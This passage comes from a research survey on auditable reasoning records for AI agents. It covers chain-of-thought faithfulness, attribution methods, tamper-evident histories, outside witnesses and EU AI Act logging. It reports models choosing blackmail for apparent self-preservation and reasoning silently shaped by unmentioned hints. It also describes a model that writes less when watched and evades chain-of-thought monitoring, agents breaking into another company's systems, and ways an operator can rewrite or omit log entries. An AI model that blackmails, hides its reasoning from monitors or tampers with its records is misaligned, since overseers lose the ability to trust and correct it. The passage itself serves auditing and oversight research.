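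They applied this to a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements such as "my survival takes precedence" disappeared after one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the outcome by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of about two to four percentage points in a two-way choice at even odds. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The stated motive seems to have been mostly a rationalisation, so training the model not to state it might leave the behaviour unchanged.

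Editing the reasoning by hand is also unreliable. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns, some handwritten and some that the model had produced at that point during resampling. The handwritten ones barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while some of the resampled ones eliminated it. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of the resampled ones. An auditor who rewrites a step and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the original step had no effect on the answer.

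Resampling is expensive. The chains in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations each, a single chain needs about 14,000. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reduce the cost by keeping the text fixed. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time and measures how much less probable the later steps become, exactly as the model had written them. It then fits an equation for each step:

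log-probability of the step = baseline + sum of the weights of the earlier steps that are present.

The number of runs through the model grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the model doesn't have to write anything new. But the result applies to just one text and doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

The equation adds up weights, so it cannot represent alternative reasons. Deleting c or d alone barely affects N, so both get a low weight, even though deleting both could make N very unlikely. Resampling one sentence at a time also misses alternative reasons. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations are limited and mention Boolean functions as an alternative.

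They also had language models rank the earlier steps that mattered most to each later step, and compared these rankings with AttriCoT's. They tested each ranking by deleting the highest-ranked steps and measuring how far the probability of the later step fell. On a set of school mathematics problems, the four models that had written the chains scored only 40–54% as high as AttriCoT. A method based on one from *Thought Anchors*, described below, scored 84–97% as high. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model that lists the grounds for its own conclusion may be poor at judging what influenced that conclusion, even if it is reasonably good at judging what supports it.

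### Looking inside the network

A mechanism called attention determines how much a language model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. Bogdan and colleagues found that some parts of this mechanism concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model plans or reconsiders. But strong attention doesn't prove influence, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This method captures only direct effects, whereas resampling also captures indirect ones.

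They compared the methods using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison with resampling | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Concentrated attention | 0.22 |
| Blocked attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

The correlation for blocked attention was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The values are good evidence that the methods have something in common, but they are too low to treat the methods as interchangeable. Two auditors who used different methods to pick the ten strongest arrows could get quite different graphs.

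Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trace the computation in Llama 3.1 8B in more detail. They replace some of the model's components with trained substitutes whose internal values are easier to interpret. Each value, called a feature, is active for only some inputs and may correspond to a recognisable concept such as multiplication. For every reasoning step, they build an attribution graph, which shows how the input words affect the next word through the active features. A classifier then uses statistics about the graph, such as its density and the strength of its features, to predict whether the step is correct.

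The table compares this classifier with the best of ten other methods that use the model's output probabilities or internal values. The ranking score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. A false alarm is a correct step that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

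| Task | Ranking score: graph | Best other method | False alarms: graph | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but outside arithmetic, the classifier would flag about four in five correct steps. It also needs training on the kind of task it will check. After training on arithmetic alone, its ranking score on the school problems was only 57.0%. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic (90.5%) and the school problems (70.6%), but worse on true/false expressions (65.2%). Zhao and colleagues consider that the method takes too much computation for routine checks.

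In one example, Llama had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched it off, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the correct answer, 147, which shows that the feature helped cause the error.

Attribution graphs could in principle show whether the verdict in the case of the well-known vendor drew on the sentence in the reasoning, on the prompt or on neither. Zhao and colleagues instead used them to test whether a step was correct, but an incorrect step can be a faithful account of how the model went wrong. The graphs also describe the model with the substitutes in place, and that version may not compute exactly what the original does.

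In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure of a whole proof in the network's internal values. They used logic puzzles with known proofs, drew each proof as a directed acyclic graph, and trained three simple predictors (probes) to recover a statement's depth in the proof, the distance between two statements, and whether a direct link joins them. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes worked best at around layer 25. The probes were not relying only on the wording, since they did much worse when the researchers withheld the rest of the puzzle or used only the words of each statement, and almost completely failed after training on shuffled labels.

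As the model wrote, the proof structure became steadily easier to recover in runs that ended with a correct answer, and stayed about the same in runs that ended with a wrong one. Zhong and colleagues then nudged the internal values of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the structure of the correct proof. They took 121 puzzles that the model had first got wrong and ran three continuations of each. Without the nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations were correct, compared with 63 after one nudge and 73 after three. The nudges hardly affected puzzles that the model had first got right. The structure therefore seems to play some part in the reasoning, although 80% of the continuations were still wrong even with three nudges.

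The probes look for the correct proof, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Someone who knows a subject well can see how an argument should go and still decide by a shortcut, and a network may do the same. For most real questions, nobody has a correct proof to compare with. The link probe also does not distinguish joint reasons from alternative ones, so even a perfect reading would not recover the support sets for S and N.

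### How often the written reasons mislead

According to Wei and colleagues, early experiments with hints by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and two later groups showed that models can fail to mention a hint that influenced them, or build an elaborate false justification for a wrong answer that the hint suggested. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found signs that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. Von Arx and Deng (2025) found that written reasoning may become more faithful on harder tasks, which would make sense if models need written steps for hard tasks but not for easy ones.

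Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the note made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the note. They then removed the note and gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish 100 times.

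The model gave the professor's answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and no single step revealed it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The model also used the word "wait", which often signals reconsideration, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

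The package review could go wrong in the same way. An agent that knows the senior engineer wants the release might recall the clean scan, leave out an ambiguous line in the review memo, and not recheck the revocation list. Every statement in its record could still be true and every link between them sound, so an auditor who checked the links one by one would find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in what the record leaves out.

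These experiments show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The researchers selected questions on which the hint worked, and the model was small.

For the largest models, the best public evidence comes from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, or how well an observer can identify what a model is doing or is about to do. The card reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). In one evaluation, Astra wrote less reasoning when it knew that someone was monitoring it. It also changed its written reasoning on request in about three cases out of five, compared with one in six for its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

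OpenAI also stated that this does not mean Astra routinely deceives its users, and Astra did better than its predecessor in several broader tests of its behaviour. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

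*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on a study by a team at OpenAI that helps to explain the trend. The study uses two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improve the ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what is written. The team considers both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

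A model's written reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable. If a model writes three accurate sentences and does the rest of its reasoning internally, an observer can learn little about how it reached its answer. A dependency record built from that text may therefore omit many of the model's reasons.

Even so, an imperfect record of reasoning can be very useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation. According to Infobae, he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

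### Are dependency records worthless if reasoning is unfaithful?

Some people may conclude from this evidence that dependency records are not worth keeping. The argument has three premises:

1. The reasons in a dependency record come from what the model writes.
2. What the model writes is often not what produced its answer.
3. A record whose reasons did not produce the answer is of no use to an observer.

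The first premise is true of systems in which a model fills in the record or another model extracts it from text, but not of rule-based programs like Doyle's, which record the inferences they make. Some agents combine the two approaches by having a model enter the premises and a program publish only what the graph accepts. The observer still has to ask why the model entered a, b, c and d, but not whether the program relied on them.

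The second premise is partly true. Models do sometimes leave out what influenced them, and the newest ones may do so more easily, but how often this happens depends on the model and the task. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the listed support explained most of the dependence, and several sources suggest that less reasoning can stay hidden on hard problems. These results don't show how often an agent that reviews packages would give the wrong reasons. A team would have to measure this for its own agent, and should treat the recorded reasons as unverified claims until it has.

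The argument fails mainly because its third premise is false. An observer can check whether a record is valid, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusions follow from them by acceptable rules, without knowing where it came from. If the agent in the opening example wrote its proof after deciding to publish, the auditor can still query the key server about a, verify the signature for b, and read the scan report and the review memo. If everything is in order, P has adequate support. The first two questions about a record, why P is acceptable and what would lose support if a given premise were withdrawn, concern only support, so an observer can answer them from a valid record even if it is unfaithful.

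This reply works best for deductive steps, such as the one from S, N and the team's policy to P, because nothing that the agent left out can undermine them. The step from c to N is not deductive, and a clean scan is only a good reason if there is no stronger evidence against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has three independent scanners, each of which misses one vulnerable package in ten. An agent set on publishing could run all three and record only a clean result. A vulnerable package would then get at least one clean scan with a probability of

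1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

instead of 10%. The entry in the record would be true, and the rule behind it would be the usual one. To catch this, the auditor needs a log of every scan, including those that the agent did not cite. So a record of reasons for a conclusion that is not deductively certain is only as good as the evidence that nothing relevant is missing.

The reply also has a more basic limit. A valid record shows that the conclusion is supported, but not why the system chose it. That can be enough for some purposes, such as telling a customer whether a package was safe to install. But the reason matters to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave in other cases, correct a fault in it or find out whether it treats people fairly.

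An experiment by Macar and colleagues illustrates the last of these. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to invite a job applicant for an interview. The researchers changed only the name on the CV, using names that readers would associate with a particular gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such information in their reasoning, but it affected which points Qwen3-8B raised. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. A rejected candidate's record might contain only accurate statements about the CV and a conclusion that follows from them. An auditor who read only that record would not discover that another name could have led to a different selection of statements.

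The team could test whether the recorded reasons produced the package agent's verdicts by comparing pairs of releases with identical premises, one from a well-known vendor and one from an unknown vendor. Some of the releases would have an invalid key. If the verdicts follow the premises in every case, the recorded reasons predict what the agent does, at least for cases like these. If the agent clears a well-known vendor's package despite an invalid key, the record must contain a false premise or a faulty step, which a validity check can find.

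The opposite error is harder to find. An agent that distrusts unknown vendors might never request a manual review for them. When a scan fails to run, N has no support, so the agent correctly records that it cannot accept P, and a validity check would confirm that record. Only the comparison with the well-known vendor, for whom the agent did request a review, would show that it had treated the two differently.

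## Keeping a complete and unaltered history

An auditor checking whether the agent treats two vendors alike has to look at decisions the agent made over weeks or months. The current graph does not show these decisions, so the auditor needs the graph's history, which records every change in order. A program can use this history to rebuild the graph as it stood on any past day.

A history can mislead if it omits some changes or if someone alters it afterwards. A technique that prevents one of these faults may not prevent the other.

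### Replaying an earlier day

In an append-only history, the system adds entries at the end and never edits or deletes old ones, so withdrawing a proposition adds an entry. Suppose the agent reviews the package on day 1. On day 2, a colleague reports that the scanner crashed before it finished, and the agent withdraws c. On day 3, the scanner's log shows that the crash interrupted the scan of another package, and the agent accepts c again.

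| Entry | Recorded | Change | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 10:00 | a, b and d accepted | Key server's reply, signature check, review memo |
| 2 | Day 1, 11:00 | c accepted | Scan report |
| 3 | Day 1, 11:05 | S, N and P accepted | S from {a, b}; N from {c} and from {d}; P from {S, N} |
| 4 | Day 2, 09:00 | c withdrawn | Colleague's report of a crash |
| 5 | Day 3, 14:00 | c accepted again | Scanner's log |

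To find out what the system accepted at noon on day 2, and on what grounds, a program applies the entries recorded by then, 1 to 4, in order. The premises that remain are a, b and d. Using the support sets from entry 3, S follows from {a, b}, N from {d}, and P from {S, N}. So the system accepted P, and its only ground for N was the manual review.

The verdict on P never changed, but for 29 hours it rested on {a, b, d} alone, whereas before and afterwards {a, b, c} was also enough. On the evening of day 3, the graph looks exactly as it did on day 1, and a log that recorded only changes of verdict would be empty for the days in between. Those 29 hours matter a great deal if the package went out on the afternoon of day 2 and the reviewer later admits to having skimmed the code.

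If the team has since corrected the program that works out support, replaying the history with today's version may give a different answer for day 2 from the one the agent acted on. The history therefore has to identify the version that was running. Storing the derived verdicts also helps, because a difference between a stored verdict and the replayed one shows that something is missing or has changed.

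### When a fact held and when the system accepted it

The table shows when the system recorded each change. As with the registry's notice, an entry also needs to show when the fact held. Database designers call these transaction time and valid time, and they call a store that keeps both bitemporal. Entry 5, for example, has a transaction time on day 3 but concerns a scan that ran on day 1.

Suppose that on day 5 the key's owner announces that someone copied the key on the evening of day 1. The agent adds entry 6, which withdraws a. If the entry contained only the time of the theft, a reader might conclude that the agent knowingly published with a stolen key. With both times, a program can answer two different questions about noon on day 2:

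| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system accept at that time? | Use only the entries recorded by then | a, b, d, S, N and P |
| What does it now accept about that time? | Use all six entries, and keep the facts that held then | b, c, d and N |

The system accepted a when it was no longer true, and did not accept c, which was true all along. An auditor judging whether the agent acted reasonably on day 2 needs to know what the system accepted then, while the team deciding which customers to warn needs to know what the system now accepts about that day.

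An outsider can also trust the transaction time more than the valid time. The transaction time comes from the system's own clock, and the outsider can check it, at least roughly. The valid time is a source's claim, which the source may later correct. If the owner announces on day 6 that the theft happened on day 3 after all, the agent adds a seventh entry and leaves the sixth in place. Anyone who asks why the team sent out warnings on day 5 can still find the date the team was relying on.

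### Where an entry came from

An entry should also identify the documents, programs and people behind it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for this called PROV. Its main categories are entities (things such as files), activities (things that happen over time) and agents (whoever is responsible). In the package review, the scan report is an entity, the run of the scanner is an activity, and the team that operates the scanner is an agent. Using PROV's standard relations, the run "used" the package file, the report "wasGeneratedBy" the run, and c "wasDerivedFrom" the report.

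Different tools can read each other's histories because the terms are standard. But recording what a belief was derived from is not enough to record its justification, because "wasDerivedFrom" links, like plain arrows, do not show whether several reasons are needed together or each is enough on its own.

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) uses PROV alongside an argument graph. A language model drafts a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions and inferences. A conventional program then adds the draft to the official record only if it passes a series of checks. One check requires every node that a model wrote to link to the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved for it, and any changes made by people. If the team finds that one model version misread scan reports, it can follow these links to every claim that version drafted.

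Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and reports no measurements. He says unsupported claims cannot enter the record, but the check only requires each claim to link to evidence from an approved source or carry the label "assumption". A claim about one package could therefore pass by linking to a clean scan report for another.

An auditor also needs to know which policy applied. Suppose the team tightens its rule on day 4, so that N now requires both a clean scan and a clean review. Publishing on day 2 would violate the new rule, because the system did not accept c that afternoon, but it did not violate the rule in force at the time. *Poster* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called ProofWeave. At the moment of decision, ProofWeave combines in one signed entry what the agent intended and attempted, what the program checking the action decided,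 and a snapshot of the policy in force. It appends the entry to a ledger, from which it builds a graph. Links suggested by a language model stay marked as inferred, and a model cannot add a recorded fact to the graph. When evidence is missing, a query returns "indeterminate" instead of "pass" or "fail".

Lupo and colleagues estimate that binding the entries in advance reduces the possible matches between actions and checks from as many as 10,201 to one. They calculated this from an assumed 101 actions and 101 checks (101 × 101 pairs) rather than testing it, and nobody would need to compare every pair in ordinary logs with a usable index. The better argument for ProofWeave is that nobody has to guess afterwards which policy applied.

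### Making every change pass through the record

If an agent records its history as a separate step, it can change its memory and omit the entry. A program can prevent this by letting the agent change a belief's status only by writing an entry, so that withdrawing a belief and recording the withdrawal are a single operation.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposes a general rule that a system make no durable change of state without a record. The system may not store a memory, clear a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists. Each record contains a claim, its type, the evidence and premises for it, the objections, the tests it failed, and what is still missing. It also includes the version of the policy behind the verdict. Corrections are new versions linked to the old ones. A program that acts on a record must add its own decision to it, and must not act if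 the record is incomplete or unreadable.

Their main example is an invented flood rescue. A forecasting program gives a success score of 0.92 to a boat's route through a northern channel, but other scores show that the forecast lies well outside the conditions where the program is reliable. The record for the claim "the channel is passable" therefore gets the verdict "defer" and lists a current view of the channel as the missing evidence. The planner holds the boat back and sends a drone, which has its own record. The drone finds debris, so a second version of the claim gets the verdict "reject", and the boat takes another route under a fourth record. An investigator could later see that the system had a confident forecast, why it did not act on it, and what it learned next.

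The rule does not cover records that the program refuses to store. A claim that gets the verdict "reject" stays in the history, but a record that breaks the required format does not, so an agent could submit several attempts and leave only the last one behind. Moghaddam's published procedure has a similar gap because it saves a draft only after the draft has passed. Chang and Chang also acknowledge that their tests check whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so a writer that invents evidence can pass them all.

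Chang and Chang have not yet evaluated TRACE empirically, and the numbers in their flood example are illustrative. They plan to run two identical agents on the same tasks for several weeks, with only one writing its memory through the records. Unless that agent makes fewer errors and repeats fewer of them, they write, TRACE is "an archive, not an instrument". There is a good argument that such a rule makes a history more complete, but no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

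Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, published in June 2026, describes a design that also logs refused proposals. It has worked out versions for medical billing and for disclosing security flaws. A change goes through four steps:

1. An agent, which sees only its own part of the shared state, proposes an action.
2. A central program works out the state that would result.
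3. The program tests this state against a list of rules and stops at the first one that fails.
4. If every rule holds, the program adopts the new state and logs the proposal as approved. If a rule fails, it keeps the old state and logs the proposal as rejected, or as escalated to a person, together with the rule and an explanation.

Suppose the agent tries ten times to publish the package after the owner has revoked the key. The shared state never changes, so a history of state changes would be empty. Sterling's log would contain ten refusals, which an auditor would want to see. But the program stops at the first failure, so a refusal that names the key does not show that the scan was in order.

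Sterling proves that each decision adds exactly one entry, that nothing else adds entries, and that entries never change. In the main text, an approved entry also contains the new state, but in the formal definition it contains only an identifier, the time, the outcome and the action. Someone who has the starting state can recover the later states by applying the approved actions in order.

The proof covers a mathematical model in which the surrounding program obeys the type rules and the central program handles one proposal at a time. The model leaves out the software that brings in outside information, such as the key server's reply. According to Sterling, a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix, which contains the proofs. This is less worrying for the argument about the log, which just requires going through a handful of operations and checking that only the three possible decisions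 touch the log. The greater risk is that real software differs from the model, for example because a second program can write to the same database.

*HANSARD* (2026) is a similar design, but it starts from the routes by which agents act. It places recorders at five points: calls to the language model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. However, if an agent had an unmonitored connection to the package registry, its actions there would leave no gap because no recorder would have numbered them.

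Even a perfect gate records only the changes that someone attempts and whatever reasons the agent gives for them. The agent that published to please a senior engineer could still list S and N as its reasons. If an agent never requests a manual review for unknown vendors, the gate has no proposal to log.

### Hash chains and outside witnesses

Someone can still rewrite a history whose entries are numbered. To make edits visible, many systems use a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces an unrelated fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, computes each fingerprint from the previous one, the entry's number and its main fields.

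Here are the three entries about c as a chain of their own. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1: c accepted | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | Day 2: c withdrawn | 7f3a | 91c2 |
| 3 | Day 3: c accepted again | 91c2 | e05b |

Suppose someone wants to hide that c was in doubt when the package went out, and changes "Day 2" in entry 2 to "Day 3". An auditor who recomputes the fingerprint of that entry gets 3d18, which does not match the stored 91c2. If the forger replaces the stored fingerprint with 3d18, entry 3 still refers to 91c2. If the forger updates that reference too, the fingerprint of entry 3 changes, as would those of all later entries. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because no remaining entry has the fingerprint that entry 3 refers to.

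These checks catch a forger who changes only part of the chain, but an operator who holds the whole chain can evade them. If the operator deletes entries 2 and 3, the remaining entry passes every check without any recalculation. If there were later entries, the operator could recompute their fingerprints in moments. Signing the entries would not help, because the operator also has the key and could sign the new versions.

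An auditor can detect this only with information that the operator cannot change. A witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, can provide it. Suppose a witness stored "3, e05b" on the evening of day 3. The shortened chain has one entry and ends in 7f3a, so the auditor can tell that the operator rewrote it. Adding two harmless entries would restore the number but not the fingerprint. If the operator extends the chain honestly, the auditor can still recompute the fingerprints of the first three entries and check that the third is e05b.

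Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source tool by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes one chained line for each tool call, model call, access to data or approval. Anyone can check the chain without an account or a key. The tool stores fingerprints and redacted summaries instead of the raw inputs, so the log reveals less about customers. The article warns that a vendor can delete an embarrassing day and reseal the chain, and that a witness run by the vendor would not reassure anyone else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that the operator controls.

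Kuan plans to fund the tool by offering a witness service, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but the argument holds no matter who runs the witness. He told Help Net Security that most current users are engineers and security researchers trying out the tool.

If a witness stores its values once a day, the operator can write an entry in the morning and remove it in the afternoon without leaving a trace. A mismatch between two stored values shows only that the history has changed. Nobody can restore the missing entries from those values, so someone else has to keep a copy of the history.

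An operator could also keep two chains and show them to different customers. The designers of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, recognised this risk but left the remedy to later work, according to *NovaFabric* (2026). *NovaFabric*, which seals the records of agent runs, adopts other researchers' remedy of requiring several independent witnesses to sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it. To show customers different chains, the operator would have to get the witnesses to sign both.

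### Actions that nobody recorded

Witnesses protect the entries they have seen, but they cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with an argument that compares two possible histories. Applied to the package review, it runs as follows:

1. In one history, every package that the agent published had approval. In the other, the agent also published one without approval and logged nothing about it.
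2. The agent's log is the same in both histories. So are the signatures, the fingerprints and the values held by the witnesses.
3. An auditor who reads only these must reach the same verdict in both cases.
4. The claim "every published package had approval" is true in one history and false in the other, so the auditor cannot confirm it.

The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the registry's own list of releases. The auditor compares it with the agent's log, looking for logged releases that never reached the registry and registry releases missing from the log. In Zhao's example, a signed and chained log contains three emails and passes every check, while the mail server shows four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so the mismatch does not prove that the agent sent it.

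Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. One would expect the hash chain to miss them, because it makes false entries as hard to alter as true ones.

A claim that every release was approved takes less evidence to refute than to confirm. One release with no approval in the log refutes it, provided the log is complete for the relevant period. To confirm it, the auditor has to account for every release and trust that the registry recorded them all. If part of the approval log is lost, the auditor cannot tell whether a missing approval was ever given, and the right verdict is that the question is undecidable.

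This method works well for actions, because publishing a package or sending an email leaves traces in other people's systems. Changes of belief, such as the agent's withdrawal of c, usually leave none. The nearest equivalent is a memory store run by a separate team, with a log of every change. The log would show that the agent's stored status for c changed at 09:00 on day 2, but not whether the model kept answering as if c were true.

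### Anchoring beliefs on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many parties copy and extend according to shared rules, which makes it hard for any one of them to rewrite. It could therefore provide evidence that a record has not been altered. *Beyond Prediction* (Wright, 2025) proposes using one to record an agent's beliefs. A proposition counts as a commitment only if the agent's memory contains it together with its justification, the inferences it came from, and the history of its updates. The agent must accept what follows from its commitments and give up at least one when they contradict each other. It accepts a proposition only when the justification is above a threshold, such as a probability of 0.95.

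A companion paper, *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025), specifies how the anchoring would work. The agent stores each step with its time and a fingerprint. A program combines the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one is left, called the Merkle root, which it publishes on a blockchain. Anyone who has a stored item and a few of the intermediate fingerprints can then prove that the item was used to compute the root.

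This specification of what to store comes close to a dependency record with its history. The 0.95 threshold is less satisfactory, because a conclusion drawn from two beliefs that each just reach it may fall below it, and the agent would still have to accept that conclusion.

Wright presents *Beyond Prediction* as a theoretical framework that ends with a blueprint, and the companion paper as a formal architecture. Neither abstract reports a working system or an experiment. The idea of anchoring agents' logs no longer depends on his papers, because *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that does this on a blockchain, and its developers say they have evaluated it. They explicitly exclude completeness from its goals, because the system protects the events that reach it but cannot ensure that every event does. Anchoring does not require a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*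 lists time-stamping services and public transparency logs among the alternatives, each of which requires trust in different parties.

Wright claims far more for his design, saying that its agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". Anchoring supports only the last of these claims, and only for entries already on the ledger. If the agent writes "the scan found nothing" without having run a scan, the fingerprint matches, the proof succeeds, and the blockchain preserves a false statement. Requiring every answer to follow from anchored statements does not help when one of those statements is false. An unbroken chain of proofs from the false scan report to N would make N look well founded.

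A valid proof does not show that the agent still holds the belief. The proof for the entry recording that the agent accepted c on day 1 remains valid on day 2, after the agent has withdrawn c. A customer who receives only that entry and its proof would wrongly conclude that the scan still counts. To avoid this mistake, the customer also needs every later entry about c, and a witness's latest values to check that no such entry is missing.

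## What the law requires of such records and what a reviewer can use

A customer can ask for those later entries only if the operator has kept them. The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, and it gives some people affected by AI decisions a right to an explanation. Dependency records would make some of the Act's duties easier to fulfil, though the Act does not mention them.

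The duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in fields such as biometrics, education and employment. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The package review probably falls outside both. Annex III does cover a program that decides which job applicants to interview, like the one Macar and colleagues simulated with changed names.

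### Logging, retention and explanation

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these logs must serve: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. The article prescribes the logs' contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

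Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The system's purpose may require a longer period, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different one.

These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A grace period largely exempts systems already on the market by those dates, until their design changes significantly.

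Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

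| Duty | Is an event log enough? | What a dependency record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Yes | The reasons behind an event |
| Make risks traceable | Partly | Which decisions relied on a faulty component |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Yes | A way to see which old entries current conclusions still need |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | No, unless the log also contains reasons | The main elements of the decision, if the recorded reasons are the real ones |

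Suppose a program that reads CVs mistakes months of experience for years. An event log lists every CV the program read. With a dependency record, the company can also find the decisions that relied on the wrong figure and would change without it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a broad reading of Article 12, which refers only to "events", but the gap the paper identifies also exists in a support graph. An explanation of the system's role should tell a rejected applicant whether a recruiter read the application or simply accepted the program's verdict, and the graph could look the same in both cases.

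The minimum retention period is also short for a system that keeps its conclusions for a long time. If an agent stores "this applicant lacks the required licence" and the company deletes the supporting log after six months, an applicant who applies again in month eight could be rejected on the basis of a stored conclusion that nobody can check. A sensible policy is to keep each log entry for as long as the system uses any conclusion that depends on it, or to stop using the conclusion when the entry is deleted.

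A technical standard could specify which events to log and in how much detail. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a draft on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. A system that complies with a European standard the Commission has recognised for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but complying with a draft does not create that presumption. Engineers can also use practical guides such as appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, which translates Article 12 into logs of each use of a model, identifiers for datasets, and records of training runs. None of these requires anyone to record which reasons were jointly necessary for a decision.

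### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A rejected applicant may want an explanation and then want the company to delete their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, for example when an organisation no longer needs their data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. These exceptions may cover the logs during the mandatory period, but they are unlikely to justify an append-only history, which keeps everything forever.

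A common compromise is to keep personal data out of the permanent record:

1. The company stores the applicant's statement in an ordinary database, together with a long random number.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the statement and the number combined.
3. It writes only the fingerprint into the permanent history.
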